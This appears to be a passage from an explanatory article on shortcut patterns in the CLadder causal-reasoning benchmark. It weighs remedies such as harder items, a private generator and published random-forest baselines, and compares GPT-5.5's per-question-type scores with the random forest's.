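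Less ambitious repairs are possible. CLadder could include many more items in which a confounder reverses the comparison, and it could ask the collider questions about other graphs too, so that the same wording sometimes has a different answer. A designer could then keep retraining the random forest and adjusting the generator until the forest scored near chance. Clarke and colleagues doubt that such fixes are easy, because many of the patterns are hard to spot and arise from the generation process itself. Each repair would also remove only the shortcuts the forest can find.

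The second remedy is to keep the generator and all of its output private, so that no model can learn from them. Clarke and colleagues note that some earlier evaluations of statistical methods for causal inference did this with some success. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The audit could trace the collider pattern to its formula only because CLadder's code was public. A private generator would need independent reviewers with access to the code, and a way to test commercial models without letting their developers keep the questions for training. Secrecy also doesn't remove shortcuts that a model can use without having learned from the generator, such as comparing the two probabilities in a treatment-effect item.

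The third remedy is to train a simpler model on the public data and publish its score alongside those of the language models. It is the easiest to adopt, and it serves the same purpose as running a copying program on Symbolic Pattern Completion. A random forest baseline that is not given the graph provides a fairly clear lower bound on the score shortcuts can achieve. A fine-tuned language model sets a higher standard, but it may have learned some correct reasoning, so another model that matches its score is not necessarily using shortcuts.

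The comparison should also cover each type of question separately. GPT-5.5 with reasoning beat the random forest by only eight points overall on CLadder, but it was 45 points ahead on deterministic counterfactuals, where the random forest's features were useless, and 10 points behind on questions about the effect of treatment on the treated.
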